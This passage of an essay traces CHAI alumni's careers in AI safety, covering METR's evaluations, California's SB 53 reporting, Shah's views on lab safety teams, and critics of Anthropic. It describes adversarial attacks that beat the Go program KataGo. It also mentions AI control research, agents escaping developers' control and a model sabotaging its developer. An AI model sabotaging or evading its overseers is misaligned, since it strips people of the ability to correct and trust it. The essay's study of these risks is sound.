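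Equal multiples may also represent unequal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

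The gap between METR's tasks and ordinary jobs is larger. Most of the tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, whereas real work tends to involve other people and unclear standards. METR's human testers also start each task without prior context, like a new hire. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model's success at a week's worth of programming is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do at a week's worth of deciding what to research.

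METR now also examines AI companies from the inside. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but kept the right to remove non-public information from what they published, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered, but outsiders have to trust its reading of evidence they can't see. An Anthropic employee would see as much or more, but would have less freedom to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

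### Chan's move to Cal OES

METR still described Lawrence Chan as a member of its technical staff in June 2026. By November, his profile on the forum LessWrong, under the name LawrenceC, read "Currently at Cal OES" and listed METR among his past employers. Cal OES is the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. The profile doesn't give his job title or start date, and neither employer appears to have announced the move.

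Michael Chen, another METR employee, made a similar move. METR describes him as a former member of its policy staff (*Michael Chen*), and he is now at Cal OES, according to a note in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report to which he contributed. His move makes Chan's entry easier to believe but doesn't confirm it.

The office's interest in AI comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which California's governor signed on 29 September 2025. The law requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, such as harm from an AI agent that has escaped their control. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, published when the bill passed. Cal OES must publish an anonymised summary of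 the incidents each year.

Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center runs the portal for these reports, and the public can also use it to report incidents.

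Under SB 53, companies mostly have to write down what they are doing and tell the state. California may soon go further. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office recommended compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting, and state powers to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. California's Government Operations Agency consulted Cal OES on the proposals, which are not yet law. Somebody in the state government would have to judge whether a company's evidence about a potentially dangerous model is sound. METR does similar work as a private body, but it has no power to compel anyone.

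### Gleave and the Go programs

Adam Gleave co-founded FAR AI in 2022, near the end of his doctorate. The nonprofit set out to do research that needs more resources than a university group has but is not yet commercially attractive. It kept close ties to CHAI. Chan has served on its board, according to FAR AI's page *Lawrence Chan*, and its best-known early result came from a joint project with CHAI. In that project, Tony Wang, Gleave and nine colleagues, including Russell and Michael Dennis, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human.

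They trained an attacking program by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarding it only for winning. The attacker never became good at Go. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

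Russell called it a silly strategy that no human would fall for, and presented it as evidence that such programs don't really understand the game. It supports his wider argument that good performance, even over millions of games, doesn't prove that a system will cope with the unexpected. But the attackers had unlimited practice against a target that could not learn from its defeats, an advantage few real opponents have.

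So could the defenders learn? FAR AI researchers, again including Gleave, tested three remedies in 2024:

- KataGo's developers had trained it on hand-made examples of the trap. A newly trained attacker still won 91% of games.
- The researchers alternated between training attackers and training KataGo to resist them, for nine rounds. A new attacker won 81%.
- They replaced the type of neural network that Go programs normally use with a vision transformer, a design borrowed from image recognition. The attacker won 78%.

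Some of these programs resisted the attacks they had trained against, but new attackers mostly found variations on the same ring. Redwood had run into a similar problem with its injury filter. Go is an unusually favourable setting for fixing this problem because the rules are exact and the defender can play unlimited practice games. The result is evidence against relying on adversarial training alone, though a system that also limits access or monitors for strange behaviour might do better.

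### Hendrycks, Filan and Gates

Dan Hendrycks was already well known for measuring AI when he finished at Berkeley. He led the creation of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that for several years was a standard way to compare language models. The Center for AI Safety, which he co-founded and directs, does technical research but addresses a much wider public than METR or FAR AI, through a course, a newsletter and a site for commentary on AI. Hendrycks has moved into international strategy. He has argued that rival states can deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, an arrangement he calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The Center for AI Safety publicised his reply to critics in the same newsletter that explained SB 53.

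Filan works at MATS, which mentors people new to alignment research and so directly addresses the shortage that Chan described in 2023. He also still hosts AXRP, where researchers explain and defend their methods in long technical interviews. One guest in 2026 was David Rein, who co-wrote the time horizon paper with Chan.

Vael Gates studied the human mind before working on alignment. As a postdoc at Stanford, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom did not work on safety, about the risks of advanced AI. Gates later joined FAR AI, which holds events for prominent people in AI, runs programmes to bring more researchers into safety, and does its own experiments.

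## Were alignment careers leaving the university, and was that good?

All five people with a recorded departure from CHAI since the start of 2024 went to Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or were about to. Companies also hire plenty of AI researchers who have never worked on alignment, so these moves alone don't show that alignment research was leaving the university. It would be more useful to compare the five with people who left Berkeley at about the same time but had studied something else.

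### Berkeley's other AI graduates

The Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR) lists 37 new PhDs in its class of 2026, in robotics, vision, language, medicine and other subjects, and 23 of them give a next step. Russell co-supervised two of the 37, Hanlin Zhu and Niklas Lauffer.

| Next step | Russell's two students | The other 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Company or start-up | 2 | 16 |
| University | 0 | 4 |
| Company and university | 0 | 1 |
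| Safety nonprofit | 0 | 0 |
| None given | 0 | 14 |

Of the 21 others who gave a next step, 16 (76%) were joining or starting a company. If each of the five people from CHAI had the same chance, all five would end up at companies about a quarter of the time, so that outcome is not very surprising.

This estimate is rough because 14 graduates have no stated destination. If none of them went to a company, the rate would fall to 46% and the chance of five in a row to 2%. If all of them did, the rate would be 86% and the chance 46%. The higher end is more plausible, since ten of the 14 were looking for work as research scientists, a job title used mostly by companies, and an eleventh was already recruiting for a start-up.

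The two groups differed more clearly in which companies they chose. Only four of the 16 were going to firms that train general-purpose models (Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab). Others were leaving to build robots, cars or chips, and one was joining a trading firm. All five from CHAI chose frontier labs. This may have more to do with language models than with alignment, because Zhu's research was on improving how such models reason. Of Russell's two students, only Lauffer describes his work as AI safety.

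Jobs at safety nonprofits are better evidence that alignment has its own job market. None of the 23 graduates was going to one, whereas five of the 27 people on CHAI's record work at one. But two of those five, Gleave and Hendrycks, each co-founded the organisation he works for, so two unusual people account for much of the difference.

None of this can show a trend. CHAI's record leans further towards companies in 2026 than in 2021, but one class from one laboratory can't show whether other AI graduates moved the same way in those five years. A fair test would follow alignment graduates and their classmates from several universities, starting before 2020. CHAI's record does rule out the strongest version of the claim, that alignment researchers have stopped becoming professors, because five of the 27 are professors now.

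### Why they might have gone

Few of the alumni have publicly explained their moves, so most accounts of the causes are inferred from when people moved or what they worked on next.

Access to large models is the best-supported reason for leaving. At Berkeley, Watkins could not have retrained gpt-oss before its release, and Shah's team needed access to DeepMind's Gopher to show goal misgeneralisation in it. Even Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who wants safety researchers to leave the labs, concedes that people inside have far more information and resources than the public. But plenty of good work doesn't need such access. Toyer and Watkins, for example, built their prompt injection game while at CHAI.

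The rise of language models is harder to separate from access, since it made access valuable. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers on their views about safety and ask what had changed those views. Shah told 80,000 Hours that, with perhaps one exception, everyone named some improvement in what AI could do, such as GPT-4. But these people already worked at the company, and the survey asked about their opinions, not their careers. Shah moved in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The same advances can also push people in opposite directions. Bengio says ChatGPT made him give up his old research to work on reducing AI's risks.

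Shah thinks most alignment research can be ordinary machine learning on current models and their near successors. If he is right, it closely resembles the research that makes models more capable. Unlike proofs about assistance games, it also needs the same equipment and engineers as that research.

The usual explanation for the moves to nonprofits is new philanthropic money after 2021. The timing fits FAR AI, founded in 2022, and METR, which became independent in 2023. The clearest figures are for LawZero, Bengio's later nonprofit, which employs none of the CHAI alumni on record. It had raised $30 million by June 2025 from donors including Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune (2025), and Bengio says Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October 2026. Money on that scale could draw people out of the labs in future, but it came too late to explain why Gleave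 and Chan chose nonprofits. Open Philanthropy had also paid for CHAI's launch, so its money was not in itself a reason to leave a university.

Pay is the most obvious explanation and the one with the least evidence. Shah doesn't mention it when he recommends joining a company's safety team, though few people would mention it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that Anthropic's shares went on sale in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so early employees who own some may now be very rich. But no CHAI alumnus is on record as working there, and a 2026 valuation doesn't show what anyone was thinking in 2022.

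### Shah on working without a veto

The case for researchers being at the labs depends on what they can change there. When 80,000 Hours asked its audience for questions to put to Shah, the most common was whether his team could stop Google DeepMind from training or releasing a model that the team thought unsafe. It can't. "Our role is advisory", Shah said in the interview, which took place in December 2025 and came out in June 2026. If the team objects and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagrees, Pichai's decision stands.

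In practice, Shah would take an objection to his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agreed, she would recommend to the next level up that the company not launch the model. Dragan, a CHAI faculty member, joined the company as head of safety. Shah says she now co-leads post-training for Gemini, the later stage of training that shapes how the model behaves. He considers this useful because she has real power over the product, but it also means that the first person to judge his objection has a product to finish.

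Shah dislikes the question about a veto because it assumes that a safety team and its employer are enemies. He describes a company that cares about safety but can do only a few things about it at once. Gemini has to follow instructions, speak many languages, run fast and meet perhaps a hundred other requirements, and a change that improves one can unexpectedly damage another. He advises outsiders to treat the company as if it were apathetic, and to spell out exactly what it needs to do and why this won't hurt anything else it cares about.

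This is a convincing description of routine safety work, where the hard part is getting a filter or a dataset into a complicated product. It is less convincing for the case the audience had in mind, a model too dangerous to release, because the company can't act on the advice without losing something. Shah says Google DeepMind won't launch a model that does badly enough on tests for present-day harms, such as inciting violence, but he gives no example of his own team stopping a launch.

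He is just as sceptical of promises. Research changes too quickly, he argues, for a company to know now what it should do in three years, and a company that wants to escape a promise will find a way. His example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company should slow down or strengthen its safeguards. The first version was full of firm commitments, and later versions softened many of them. Shah thinks the softening was right and the original wording a mistake. He trusts Google's statements more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because Google is so reluctant to promise anything. (He was speaking for himself, not for Google.)

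The prediction, at least, has held up since the recording. Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which mostly dropped the word "commitment", before the interview came out. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that companies that once broadly prohibited military work were now pursuing it. If Shah is right that promises don't bind these companies, a researcher who joins one because of its promises has little to hold it to later.

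Shah wants outside auditors rather than promises. The auditors would have enough access to study a company in detail and would publish what they find, probably with some redactions. He agreed with his interviewer that the closest model is a central bank, whose experts are in constant contact with the banks they supervise. METR's October 2026 examination of Anthropic came close to what Shah wants, but the company's heavy redactions showed the weakness of allowing them.

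### His career advice

Shah argues for joining a lab on the grounds that company safety teams probably have the most influence on the technical work that makes AI systems safe. The job he describes differs from doctoral research. At the time of the interview, his team had less need than two years earlier for people who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it, and more need for software engineers who will take the obvious measure and get it working. The team was hiring much less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

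For people who stay outside and want a company to use their research, he has blunt advice:

- Ask someone at the company whether the project would be useful before starting it.
- Offer a solution or a way of measuring a problem, because a better understanding of the problem alone will rarely be enough.
- Use the simplest method that works, and check how much computing power and delay it adds.

Shah thinks academic publishing encourages the opposite, because it rewards complicated methods and seldom catches researchers who put too little effort into the simple methods they compare theirs with. This may be a fair complaint about incentives, but he is judging universities by how well they supply companies. Yet he also says that research that only improves understanding is worth doing and may lead to better solutions later.

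Two of Shah's other answers weaken the case for moving into a lab, because they suggest that a small outside group shaped a large lab's plans. When Wiblin asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, Shah chose the work on AI control by Redwood Research, the nonprofit where Chan once worked. Redwood had shown how to evaluate whether safeguards would hold if a model were working against its developers. Shah expects Google DeepMind to rely on arguments of this kind, in the medium term, to show that Gemini is safe to use internally.

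He also described two options he would consider if he had to change careers, neither of which requires a job at a lab. One was to work on a better safety scorecard for AI companies, like AI Lab Watch, which one man runs by reading the companies' safety documents line by line. The other was to help governance work speed up when AI research does.

### Leaving OpenAI and Anthropic

Rosie Campbell, a former assistant director of CHAI, joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for its API, then moved to policy research with Miles Brundage. She left in late 2024, after Brundage had gone and OpenAI had dissolved its AGI Readiness team. In her farewell message, she told colleagues that she could pursue the company's mission better from outside and no longer saw a place there for her kind of work. Some of the previous year's changes had unsettled her, but she was grateful that OpenAI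 had supported neglected and slightly odd research.

Shah's account of escalation covers how advice travels up a company that wants a safety team. Campbell's experience points to a further risk, that a company may decide it no longer wants a particular team, leaving nobody to give the advice. One departure doesn't show how often this happens.

By the autumn of 2026 the argument had become much more heated. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Others had left labs with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). They could speak out while employed there, which is a point in favour of staying, but they did not control the company's direction.

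Bengio discussed Coxon's story in an open letter on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Coxon had described colleagues who accepted that the race was happening, kept their heads down and tried to make their own part of it safe. Bengio writes that he recognised the attitude, having for years believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He says he isn't judging those who stay, but he thinks company safety work is failing to slow the race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

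Bengio rejects the usual defence of staying at a lab, that a rival or China will otherwise build these systems first, because he thinks no company or country is ready to build them safely. His objection would apply to all the labs, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where nine of CHAI's alumni work. Bengio has an interest in the outcome, since he also uses his letter to recruit for LawZero. He doesn't address the strongest argument against his advice, which is that a lab would carry on without the people who left and would have fewer staff inclined to object.

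Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, takes that objection seriously. (CHAI's directory has a former intern of the same name.) He writes that many safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He chose to join METR because, he argues, outsiders can't see what is happening at the frontier, so a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He doubts that governments will be willing to slow AI development as long as outsiders can't see this.

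Shah and Benton disagree about how much danger there is, but both want independent checks, for related reasons. Shah thinks the main obstacle to a global pause is that people don't agree AI would take over, and that good evidence would do the most to settle the question. The strongest evidence might be a model caught trying to sabotage its own developer. Company staff would probably see this first, and it couldn't settle the question unless people outside the company learned of it.

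### The statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. It said that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, and ended by calling it "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says that the centre joined the coalition, but in its newsletter the centre acknowledges that it led the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

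Three of them have close ties to CHAI: Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now at MIT; and Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director. Nitzberg gave his CHAI title but signed as an individual, not on behalf of the centre. None of the hundred or so signatories displayed on the site lists Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as a current employer. That is some evidence that it's useful to have researchers at universities and nonprofits, since they can attack a company by name without attacking their own employer.

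One of the coalition's main charges is that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Shah also discussed. In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) reports the Center for AI Safety's claim that Anthropic did this in February by dropping its commitments to pause on its own. Shah sees changes of this kind as correcting promises that a company should never have made, while the coalition sees them as a betrayal by a company that had used those promises to recruit people. Both can be right, since the new policy may be more realistic and some employees may have joined because of the old one.

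Anthropic had already answered much of this criticism before the statement appeared. After Coxon resigned, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and the Responsible Scaling Policy itself. In October, chief executive Dario Amodei replied to another critic that Anthropic's strategy has always been a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier raises the standard for everyone else, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026).

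Amodei's argument would justify a safety researcher's move to a lab if rivals copy the better practices and those practices help more than the extra competition hurts by speeding everyone up. Shah similarly hopes that scorecards will lead companies to compete to be rated safest, but he says the companies would first have to accept a scorecard as fair.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that if safety mainly needs competent people who care, Anthropic could plausibly manage it, but if the problems go well beyond that, the outlook is grim for every company. The
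 case for joining a company can be judged the same way. Shah expects ordinary engineering to prevent the worst outcomes, so he wants more good engineers at the companies building the models. If he is wrong, those engineers will be helping a dangerous project run more smoothly, and the people who didn't join will be best placed to say so publicly.
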